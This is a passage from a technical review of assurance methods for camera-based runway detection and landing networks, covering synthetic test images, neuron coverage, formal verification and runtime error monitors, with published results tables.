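All of these methods might keep labels accurate enough for detecting a truck but not for landing an aircraft. When the runway is distant, moving one edge by one pixel can change the estimated distance by hundreds of metres. If the generator moves the runway without the label changing to match, a network could be marked wrong for reading the image correctly, or marked right because it made the same mistake as the generator.

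Bougacha and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when building LARD 2.0, because the same coordinates appear in slightly different places in each image source. They considered a label unusable if a runway corner was off by even a few metres. To correct the coordinates, they captured each runway threshold from directly above in every source and trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled images to find the corners. They also discarded many flawed images. Each source could in theory have supplied about 30,000 images, but only about 18,000 from Bing Maps remained.

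A generated image has no underlying coordinates to correct, so someone would have to re-mark the corners on at least a sample. If none of 300 randomly chosen images had a corner shifted by more than a pixel, the share of bad labels would probably be below 1 percent.

### Checking that generated images look real

The usual way to measure the realism of generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance. A pretrained network converts each picture into a list of features, and software compares the real pictures ($r$) with the generated ones ($g$):

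$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term compares the average features $\mu$, and the second compares how the features vary together, using the covariance matrices $\Sigma$. Zhu and colleagues point out that the result is biased for small samples, and that a small overall distance does not show that the generated images include all the variation found in real ones. Other measures compare a generated image with a real one from a similar viewpoint, but such a real image is seldom available for rare weather.

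Zhu and colleagues' own measure compares types of airport and does not need matching pairs of images. They applied it to 404 images from their simulator and 469 real ones from LARD and YouTube. A simulated image passed if it was usually closer to real images of its own type of airport than to those of at least two of the three other types. In five selected runs, 90 to 95 percent of the simulated images passed, but only 20 of the 41 coastal images from the middle of the approach passed in four of those runs.

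The result also varied by chance, because the software that reduces the features to two dimensions gives a different map each time. The pass rate for urban images from the middle of the approach ranged from 54 to 100 percent. Merging the coastal and urban categories raised the overall average to 98 percent over 50 runs, but this is an easier test, and the team evaluated only 307 of the 404 simulated images.

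### Do the results carry over to real conditions?

The evidence from everyday photographs is mixed. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often gave little or no protection against natural ones, such as photographs from a new source. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected real blurry photographs and found that classifiers ranked in much the same order on them as on artificially blurred ones.

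The two results are compatible if an artificial corruption predicts the effect of the condition it imitates but not the effects of unrelated conditions. A landing network that does well on artificially blurred images would then probably cope with a slightly unfocused lens, but its behaviour at a desert airport would still be unknown. Neither study used runway images or tested how accurately a network locates corners.

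The closest evidence for landing comes from runway detectors trained on simulated images that include night scenes. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used private Airbus photographs and images from the X-Plane flight simulator. They trained one detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports, and others on 10,000 simulated images, half of them night scenes, from 199 airports. They tested every detector on 200 real day images and 200 real night images from eight airports absent from the training data. The table gives average precision out of 100, averaged over several overlap thresholds.

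| Training images | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with training that aligns real and simulated features | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Training on simulated images clearly helped detectors on real night images. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the simulated night images, because Chigot and colleagues do not report night scores for detectors trained only on simulated daytime images. Those detectors would also have seen many more airports than the one trained on real images.

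The study also tested whether simulated images are useful for training, not whether they can replace real images in tests. To use a score on simulated images as safety evidence, a developer would need to know that it predicts the score on real ones, and the paper reports no scores on simulated night images to compare with the real results. All the detectors did much worse on real night images than on real day images, so including a condition in training did not make the detectors safe in that condition.

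Darkening daytime photographs would probably have been a poor substitute for these night images, because at night the runway appears mainly as rows of lights. Its shape remains, but its texture and colours change. Testing on the 200 real night images revealed the drop from 58.6 to 15.2. A small set of real images like this is valuable for checking an image generator, but for the rarest conditions even 200 photographs may not exist.

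### Neuron coverage

Altered images are cheap, so a developer could go on making them for ever. Ordinary software has a partial stopping rule in code coverage, but a single runway image executes nearly all of a network's code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. If $N$ is the set of neurons and $T$ is the set of test images, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\lvert \{ n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T \} \rvert}{\lvert N \rvert}$$

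where $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on image $x$ and $t$ is a threshold. If four of a network's six neurons exceed the threshold on some test image, coverage is 67 percent. The hope was that inactive neurons would point to untested behaviour, much as unexecuted code does. On three small networks for reading handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images reached only 58 to 84 percent, so the measure at least seemed harder to satisfy than code coverage.

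The analogy is weak, though, because a line of code often has a purpose that a reviewer can state, while a neuron usually contributes a little to many predictions. An active neuron can also take a wide range of values, and an error may occur at only some of them. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports finding faulty corner-case behaviour even after coverage reached 100 percent.

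Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured coverage on the small taxiing network that takes 8 × 16 pixel images. About a third of its neurons did not activate on any of 7,386 test images, even with the threshold at zero. The tests may have missed some behaviour, which would call for more tests, or the network may not need those neurons, which would call for a smaller network. The coverage figure cannot distinguish between these explanations.

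Usman and colleagues also showed that the basic measure, neuron coverage, can fail to distinguish between different test sets. In a digit-reading network, 800 images of a single digit activated every neuron, as did 800 images of all ten digits. They trained another network to answer "7" whenever a white square appeared in the corner. Adding images with the square to a test set lowered accuracy from 98.5 to 89.6 percent, but neuron coverage barely changed. Finer measures, which divide each neuron's range into sections or count values outside the range seen in training, did increase.

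Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of the idea in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two algorithms that search for small, harmful pixel changes so that the changes would also activate more neurons, which increases coverage. Using eight networks for digits, everyday photographs and road driving, they generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images in total. Of 64 correlations between coverage and errors, only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 44 of 64 correlations negative.

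A developer who made runway images to raise neuron coverage could therefore get stranger images that reveal fewer faults. The study measured correlation, and all the faults it examined came from deliberate attacks, so it does not rule out that coverage could help find natural errors. But *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that the earlier successes came from the search for harmful pixel changes rather than from high coverage.

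### Other ways to decide when to stop

One replacement uses the network's internal activations to measure how far each test image is from the training data. A good test set should contain images that are surprising to various degrees, so developers divide the range of distances into bands and count how many the tests reach. This approach is appealing for rare conditions, but results vary. In *NPC* (2022), one version of the measure usually rose when the researchers added images that the network got wrong, but it did not change for one of the networks. Another version responded better to deliberate attacks than to natural errors, which matter more for landing.

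Neural Coverage (NLC), a metric proposed in 2023, measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) found that adding tests can lower the score. If a neuron's activations on two images are +10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two images with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the first two images are still in the set.

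Adding an image can lower the NLC score. The original method ignores any image that does so, which makes the result depend on the order of the images. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test set 20 times, the score differed by as much as 10 percent. NLC may still help to guide a search for new images, but it has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to judge how much testing remains.

Coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) never falls when an image is added, and it has a clear maximum. Regulators can also understand a finding such as "no test had low sun on a wet runway", but engineers must list the conditions first. A related method, input domain coverage, learns features from the images and counts which combinations the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection, but engineers may find the learned features hard to name.

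Apparently no published study has tested whether higher ODD coverage finds more faults in a landing network. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by planting realistic faults, such as mistakes developers make in training, and counting how many the tests catch. A team developing a landing network could plant such faults in copies of it, then compare test sets of equal size that cover different shares of the ODD. If the sets with higher coverage did not catch more faults, filling every cell would be a weak reason to stop testing.

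## Can mathematical proof cover conditions that tests miss?

Even with well-chosen test images, a network could still fail on an image that lies between two of them. Conventional software has the same problem. Valentin and colleagues point out that DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification, because tests cannot show that errors are absent. Formal verification tries to fill that gap with a mathematical proof that covers infinitely many inputs at once.

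### What a verifier proves

A neural network verifier takes a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and tries to establish that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For a landing network, $X$ might contain every image that differs only slightly from one runway photograph, and $Y$ every prediction within two pixels of the network's prediction for that photograph. The verifier may prove the statement, find a counterexample in $X$, or run out of time.

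The simplest method is interval propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer instead of a single number. Take a toy network with two pixels, each with a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 10h_1 - 10h_2$$

The output $y$ is the position of a runway corner, and it equals 10 when both pixels are 0.5. An engineer wants to prove that $y$ always stays between 8 and 12.

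1. The sum of the pixels is between 0.8 and 1.2, so $h_1$ is too.
2. Their difference is between −0.2 and 0.2. The maximum turns negative values into zero, so $h_2$ is between 0 and 0.2.
3. The lowest possible output combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, giving 8 − 2 = 6. The highest is 12 − 0 = 12.

This proves only that $y$ is between 6 and 12. The lower limit is lower than necessary because step 3 combines values that cannot occur together. When $h_1$ is 0.8, both pixels must be 0.4, which makes $h_2$ zero.

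Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the output simplifies to $20x_2$. Otherwise, $h_2$ is zero and the output is $10(x_1 + x_2)$. Both expressions are always between 8 and 12, and the two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion cases. Practical verifiers therefore start with fast, loose bounds and split into cases only where necessary.

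### Why small pixel changes describe weather badly

Most proofs about image networks assume that each pixel can change independently by up to some limit $\varepsilon$. The resulting set of images is easy to define, but it represents real conditions poorly.

Suppose the tarmac in a photograph has a brightness of 0.3 and the grass 0.5. Haze that replaces half of the scene's light with a glow of 0.9 changes these to 0.6 and 0.7. To include the hazy image, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.3. But when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the set already contains an image with the runway erased and an identical one drawn beside it. A good network should give a different answer for that image, so it could not pass.

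Haze changes pixels together according to a rule, but pixel limits also admit images that break this rule, which don't belong in the useful set. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to pixel limits for changes of viewpoint and shadows.

Other conditions can't easily be described by a rule. Repainting a runway changes a few pixels by a large amount, in a pattern that depends on the paint. An unfamiliar object could look like almost anything. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established method for modelling the range of real images a system might encounter.

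### Brightness and contrast

Venus, a verifier from Imperial College London, splits neurons into cases as above and passes the unresolved cases to a general-purpose optimiser. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied it to a Boeing network that classifies obstacles as vehicles, people or unfamiliar objects. The network has about 100,000 neurons and takes 255 × 255 pixel colour images. They checked whether the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to $\varepsilon$.

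The researchers chose 20 images that the network had classified correctly and allowed two hours for each. Venus proved the property for all 20 at a limit of 0.0001, for six at 0.001 and for none at 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004. The 20 proofs therefore cover only changes too small for such an image to record. The network also had an overall error rate of about 30 percent, and a proof for one correctly classified image is not evidence about other images.

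Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, extended Venus to a Boeing landing network with 75 layers and about two million parameters. The network finds 16 points on the runway in a greyscale image 112 pixels square. The property to be proved was that none of the points would move to a different pixel. The table gives the results for 20 images, with a time limit of three hours.

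| Change allowed | Proved | Counterexample | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent noise, up to 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent noise, up to 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The brightness proofs cover much larger changes than the noise proofs because a brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, whereas noise can alter each of the 12,544 pixels separately. A brightness range of 0.05 is about 13 steps in an 8-bit image, enough for a modest exposure error. The proof assumes that the light changes equally everywhere, so it does not cover a cloud's shadow across half the runway.

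The property also compares each new prediction with the network's original prediction instead of the true position, so a consistently wrong network would pass, as in metamorphic testing. The network works on a reduced image in which each pixel covers about 36 × 28 pixels of the original photograph, so even a predicted point that does not move gives only a rough location.

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) bound how far each side of a predicted runway box can move when noise, brightness or contrast changes, then calculate the smallest overlap with the true box that those bounds allow. Their runway network takes 256 × 256 pixel images and, judging by its layer sizes, has about 17 million parameters. They tested the method on 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather. The required overlap was one half, which on its own is too loose for landing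 because a predicted box could be half as tall as the true box and still meet it.

### Using the geometry of the camera

A formula can describe exactly how a camera's view of a flat surface changes as the camera moves. Durand, Gariel and colleagues use this formula to prove properties for a whole range of camera positions or angles. They calculate each pixel's brightness at several sample angles, then work out the limits on its brightness between those angles.

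For example, suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.5 at a yaw angle of 0 degrees and 0.6 at 1 degree, and can change by at most 0.2 per degree. Its brightness between those angles then cannot exceed

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.6}{2} + \frac{0.2 \times 1}{2} = 0.65$$

The software uses this kind of limit to check and correct upper and lower bounds on every pixel. An adapted version of Venus then carries the bounds through the network. In a case study, the method exposed weaknesses to camera motion in a network that decides whether a runway is visible. The researchers had to shrink the images to 32 × 32 pixels so that current verifiers could handle them. The proof assumes a known lens, a mostly flat scene and nothing blocking the view. It can cover an unusual yaw angle, but only in the lighting and weather of the original image.

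In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) start from the aircraft's position instead of a photograph. Using only the camera's specifications and the runway's dimensions, they calculate the weights of a network that draws the two edges of the runway as a camera would see them. At 640 × 480 pixels, the network's largest layer has about 4.9 million units.

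1. Before flight, the software divides the possible views of the runway into small regions. For each region, it calculates every pixel that the runway's edges could occupy and makes a mask from them.
2. In flight, it applies each mask to the black-and-white camera image, which removes everything outside those pixels.
3. It checks which masked image contains lines at the angles and distances expected for its region.
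4. An ordinary trained network estimates the aircraft's position and pitch. The software keeps the estimate if it is consistent with the matching region, and otherwise substitutes the centre of the region.

The error is then at most $4L\delta$, where $\delta$ is the size of a region and $L$ limits how much the aircraft's state can change for a given change in the view. This guarantee holds for a trained network of any size.

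The theorem assumes that nothing else in the scene looks like a possible view of the runway. A parallel taxiway could break this assumption, and the river and bridges that confused Daedalean's system might have done so too. The theorem also assumes that no other object affects the pixels close to the runway, which may not hold if a lorry is on the threshold. It therefore doesn't cover some of the rare scenes that most need a guarantee.

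The experiment also differed greatly from real flight. The runway was 30 cm long, the camera stayed on its centreline, and the 27 regions covered only 20 cm of height and 20 cm of distance. Preparing the regions took about nine hours. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report position errors for two images, both within the bound.

A newer version trains the pose estimator itself to have a provable error limit. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) restrict how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes. They then measure the network's error at 5.8 million camera poses on a grid and add a margin for the poses in between. For a scale model of runway markings, the largest error on the grid was 1,963 mm and the margin was 70 mm, so the guaranteed limit is 2,033 mm.

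That limit is hardly useful when the camera is only 1.2 to 4 m from the markings. The restriction that makes the proof possible probably reduces accuracy. On a road sign, the certified network's median error was 57 mm, compared with 5 mm for a standard geometric solver, although the solver gave a usable answer for only 82 percent of views. The guarantee does not cover a large object in front of the target or a change in lighting across the whole image.

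### A generated stand-in for the camera

A generative model can learn the link between position and image from examples when no formula describes it. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* trained one on 10,000 simulated images from a 200 m stretch of runway. The model's inputs are the aircraft's offset from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a painted dash is in view. Its output feeds into the taxiing network, so the combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

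This made it possible to prove something about the aircraft's whole path. The researchers divided the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier found the furthest left and right the network could steer. The software used these limits to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated the calculation until it had identified the starting cells that could never lead off the runway.

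The proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn.

Adaptive stress testing had made the same network steer the aircraft off the taxiway with pixel changes of only 0.028. The two results are compatible because the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and the generator presumably cannot produce those harmful patterns. For the same reason, the proof does not cover rain, darkness or other runways.

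The researchers measured how closely the generator could reproduce each of its training images. This check can reveal that a generator leaves out part of its training data, as it did for an alternative version that never drew the centreline dashes properly, but it cannot identify weather missing from the training data. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs, because extreme values often produced images with artefacts.

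The networks were also small. The generator has four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 230,000 parameters. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the researchers made the calculation manageable by shrinking the images and replacing their original convolutional generator with this smaller network, which imitates it.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

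*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* avoids the size problem by leaving the network out of the proof. It replaces the camera and Boeing's 24-layer TaxiNet with a table of how often the network makes each kind of mistake. For example, when the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet recognised this in 67.5 percent of images and reported a turn to one particular side in 30.4 percent.

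A program called PRISM combines these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate two probabilities: that the aircraft will go more than 8 m from the centreline, and that it will turn more than 35 degrees from it. A calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. Discarding images that failed a check on the network's neurons lowered both probabilities. When the team added confidence intervals for the measured error rates, they could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

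The result depends on the stated assumptions that the 11,108 images are representative and that conditions do not change in service. The model also draws each step's error independently, whereas real errors tend to persist. If TaxiNet has a 30.4 percent chance of reporting that false turn, the chance of three in a row is about 2.8 percent when the errors are independent. If a shadow causes the error and stays in view, the chance could be close to 30 percent.

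In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the conditions change by dividing the images into bright and dark and making a separate table for each. TaxiNet's heading estimate was right in 91 percent of the bright images but only 54 percent of the dark ones. The next table gives the highest probability of an excessive deviation over 40 steps, for an aircraft that is at least 90 percent likely to start straight and on the centreline.

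| Lighting | Probability of excessive deviation |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The combined figure is ten times too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones. If only 1 percent of the images had been dark, the combined figure would have looked reassuring. Separate tables solve this only for conditions that an expert has listed and photographed.

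### How large a network can verifiers handle?

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove about it. Venus handled a network with two million parameters when only brightness varied, but proved nothing about the same network when every pixel could vary by 0.001. Error tables work for a network of any size because they use only its inputs and outputs.

Recent work has improved the sets of inputs that proofs cover more than it has increased the size of the runway networks. The 2026 camera-motion study needed smaller images than Boeing's landing study. Bougacha and colleagues still used the Boeing study in 2026 as their example of formal verification for landing. The Boeing study's extended version of Venus supports convolutions and similar operations, but its published list of supported operations does not include the attention layers used in vision transformers,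 such as the landing network that Valentin and colleagues inspected.

### What is a proof still worth?

Suppose a verifier proved that a landing network keeps every corner within two pixels of its true position for all images in a set $X$. The developer would still have to show that real approaches produce only images in $X$. If 300 independent approaches produced only such images, the share of approaches that leave $X$ would probably be below 1 percent. A perfect score on 300 test approaches gives the same bound on failures, and both bounds are equally weak evidence about wildfire smoke. A single smoky image outside $X$ would show that the proof does not cover smoke, but someone would have to think of checking one.

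Inside $X$, however, a proof is stronger than any number of tests because it rules out failure even at the worst combination of values. This is useful for variations that engineers can describe exactly, such as exposure errors or a slightly tilted camera mount. Once a team has proved its network safe against these, it can use its limited test flights and real images for conditions that no formula describes. When the proof fails, the team gets a counterexample, which is a specific image to investigate, but if it then retrains the network, it has to repeat the proof.

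A proof could also rule out mistakes too rare to appear in the data. TaxiNet never placed the aircraft on the right of the centreline in 398 images taken from far to the left, so the PRISM model gives that mistake a probability of zero. The data show only that it probably happens less than 0.75 percent of the time. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* suggests using formal proofs to guarantee that such mistakes cannot happen. Such a guarantee would be useful even if it covered only a limited set of images.

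## Can the aircraft detect an image that its network cannot handle?

In service, the camera will sometimes record a scene that neither the proofs nor the tests covered. A runtime monitor checks each image or prediction during flight and rejects those that the rest of the system should not use. If a monitor caught every wrong prediction, even a mediocre network would be safe to use, and the only drawback would be the time the aircraft spent without camera guidance.

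### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues classify monitors by whether they examine the flight conditions, the image, or the values the network computes. They built a simple monitor of each kind for a runway detector and connected them in series, so the system uses a prediction only if all three accept it.

The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude without using the image. It takes position from a receiver such as GPS and attitude from inertial sensors, then compares six numbers with fixed limits. Three of the limits define the approach cone. The others allow up to 10 degrees of roll or yaw to either side, and a pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. Engineers can verify rules this short by conventional methods. However, the monitor does not check weather or lighting, because the dataset does not record them. If the monitor relies on satellite navigation, it also stops working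 when the navigation signal fails, which is when an independent camera would be most useful.

The OOD monitor compares simple statistics of the image with those of the training images:

1. For every training image, software calculates the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. It fits a curve called a beta distribution to the values of each property.
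3. It treats the extremes of each curve, such as the outermost 1 percent, as unfamiliar.
4. In flight, it rejects an image if any of the four properties has an extreme value.

Smoke that made the whole scene pale would probably reduce the saturation and the edges enough for the monitor to reject the image. A lorry on the runway would hardly change any of the four properties, so the monitor is much better suited to covariate shifts than to semantic ones.

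To detect likely errors, Dario and colleagues use box abstraction, which is described in *Outside the Box* (2019). This method stores the ranges of the network's internal values that normally accompany a correct answer.

1. Software runs the network on the training images and records its values in a late layer for each runway it finds correctly.
2. It groups similar records into clusters.
3. For each cluster, it stores the lowest and highest number recorded for every value. These limits form a box.
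4. In flight, it accepts a detection only if its values are all inside at least one box.

Suppose the layer has two values, and three correct detections in a cluster gave (2.0, 0.5), (2.2, 0.6) and (2.4, 0.9). The box then runs from 2.0 to 2.4 on the first value and from 0.5 to 0.9 on the second. A new detection with (2.3, 0.8) passes, and one with (2.3, 1.4) does not. The check requires very little computation, but the box also includes combinations that none of these detections produced, such as (2.4, 0.5).

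Many published "OOD detectors" examine the network's internal values or its confidence. Dario and colleagues count these as out-of-model-scope monitors, because an odd internal value may mean the image is unusual or the network has misread an ordinary one. The atom-based classifier of Valentin and colleagues also examines internal values, but it looks for missing runway features rather than errors.

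### An unfamiliar image is not the same as an error

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor's purpose is to reject wrong predictions. Researchers adopted OOD detection as a substitute because networks usually do well on familiar images and worse on others. As the earlier runway examples showed, even a perfect OOD detector would reject some correct predictions and accept some wrong ones.

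The boundary of "unfamiliar" is also hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of everyday pictures in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent. These figures don't show at which step the pictures became out of distribution. Whether a prediction is wrong is much clearer, at least for images with known answers.

To measure how much the difference matters, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image. They tested it with two networks on 27 collections of new classes of object, altered pictures or deliberate attacks. New classes should be the easiest case for the detector, because the network can't be right about a class it has no label for. But it still missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most of the tests with new classes, because the network also made mistakes on familiar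 images. With altered pictures and attacks, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

These figures probably overstate how useful OOD detection would be in service, because unfamiliar images are much more common in such tests. Suppose a network is wrong on 1 percent of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. If half of all images are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector catches 99 percent of the errors. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it catches only about 9 percent.

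Scoring monitors on the errors they catch can also change which one looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that box abstraction caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out when they scored them on OOD detection. Fitting the boxes only to training images that the network classified correctly raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, with very little change in false alarms.

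According to *OODBench* (2026), research has been moving from detecting new classes to detecting failures. There is still a reasonable case for OOD monitors. Developers need labelled images of a condition to measure how well a monitor detects errors in it. For a condition nobody foresaw, rejecting unusual-looking images may be the only precaution available, even if it discards some correct predictions.

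### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors with YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. A predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 0.7 to count as correct. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported a false one.

They scored each monitor with three numbers. If $n$ is the number of images, then

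$$\mathrm{SG} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{RH} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong, accepted}}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{AC} = \frac{n_{\text{right, rejected}}}{n}$$

The safety gain (SG) is the share of all images on which the monitor stops an error. The residual hazard (RH) is the share on which the monitor misses an error, and the availability cost (AC) is the share on which it discards a good prediction. SG and RH add up to the network's error rate, and SG and AC add up to the share of images rejected. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first three.

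| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Images rejected | Error rate of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| ODD and box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| OOD and box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 18.0% |
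| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Without a monitor, the network erred on about 20 percent of images. All three monitors together cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, so they missed about half of the errors. They also discarded good predictions on 31 percent of all images.

Most of that improvement came from rejecting so many images. Discarding 40.8 percent of them at random would have removed 0.082 of the hazard, compared with 0.097 for the monitors. An image that passed all three checks still had a 17.7 percent chance of containing an error. Only the box monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors. About 38 percent of the images it rejected contained an error, compared with 22 percent for each of the other two monitors.

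This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the cone even when the network's prediction is correct, because the network only has to be shown to work within the ODD's limits. The OOD monitor's rejections are harder to justify. If its cutoffs excluded 1 percent at each end of the four curves, it should have rejected at most about 8 percent of images like those in training, but it rejected 19 percent. Images of 22 runways probably did not show enough of the ordinary variation between airports.

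Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, and their results support this. Individually, the three monitors missed 77, 80 and 80 percent of the errors. If their misses were independent, the three together would miss about 49 percent, close to the measured 52 percent. But adding more monitors of this quality would not solve the problem, because reducing the hazard to one image in 10,000 would take about 35 independent monitors as good as the box monitor, and together they would reject about 95 percent of the good predictions.

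Among the counted errors, a missed runway is less dangerous than a misplaced one, because the rest of the system can detect that it has no estimate. The detector's precision (0.869) and recall (0.781) suggest that a large share of the errors were missed runways. A safety case would need separate figures for the two kinds of error.

### When the monitor rejects everything

The researchers then ran the OOD and box monitors on the filter-altered images described earlier. The next table gives results for the OOD monitor alone, including every case where it reduced the residual hazard to zero.

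| Alteration | Network error rate | SG | RH | AC | SG + AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, strong | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 1.000 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.579 | 1.000 |
| Defocus blur, strong | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.000 | 0.384 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian noise, weak | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.998 |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
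| Gaussian noise, strong | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 1.000 |
| Fog, strong | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.947 |
| Fog, weak | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.400 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.194 |

In all six cases with zero residual hazard, the safety gain and the availability cost add up to about one, which means the monitor let no errors through because it rejected essentially every image. It detected the alteration but did not separate wrong predictions from right ones. With weak noise, the network was right on 68 percent of the images, and the monitor rejected almost all of those too.

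Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such data because these conditions are rare. That is reasonable if the aircraft has a safe fallback, such as a go-around or a different navigation source. A noisy sensor or an unfocused lens would probably affect the whole approach, so the aircraft would lose camera guidance throughout, perhaps in poor visibility when the pilot most needs it. Average availability over many flights could still be high even if some approaches had no camera guidance at all.

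The last row is more worrying. With medium frosted blur, the OOD monitor accepted 81 percent of the images, and the network was wrong on about 41 percent of those, slightly more than if the monitor had rejected images at random. Adding the box monitor left this error rate at about 41 percent. If frost on the lens caused the blur, similar errors might continue for many seconds.

The box monitor, which had been the most selective on ordinary images, did badly under strong noise. The network was wrong on 82 percent of these images, but only 36 percent of those the box monitor rejected were errors. This is possibly because the monitor examines the network's internal values for each runway it reports, so the monitor has nothing to check if noise makes the network miss the runway altogether. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly unusual images first and applying the box monitor to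 the rest. They judge the availability of the present monitors too low for safety-critical use, but they chose simple methods to illustrate each category, and other methods may perform considerably better.

### Checking the corners against the shape of the runway

Valentin and colleagues' 2025 landing system uses the runway's surveyed shape to test whether the predicted corners could belong to that runway.

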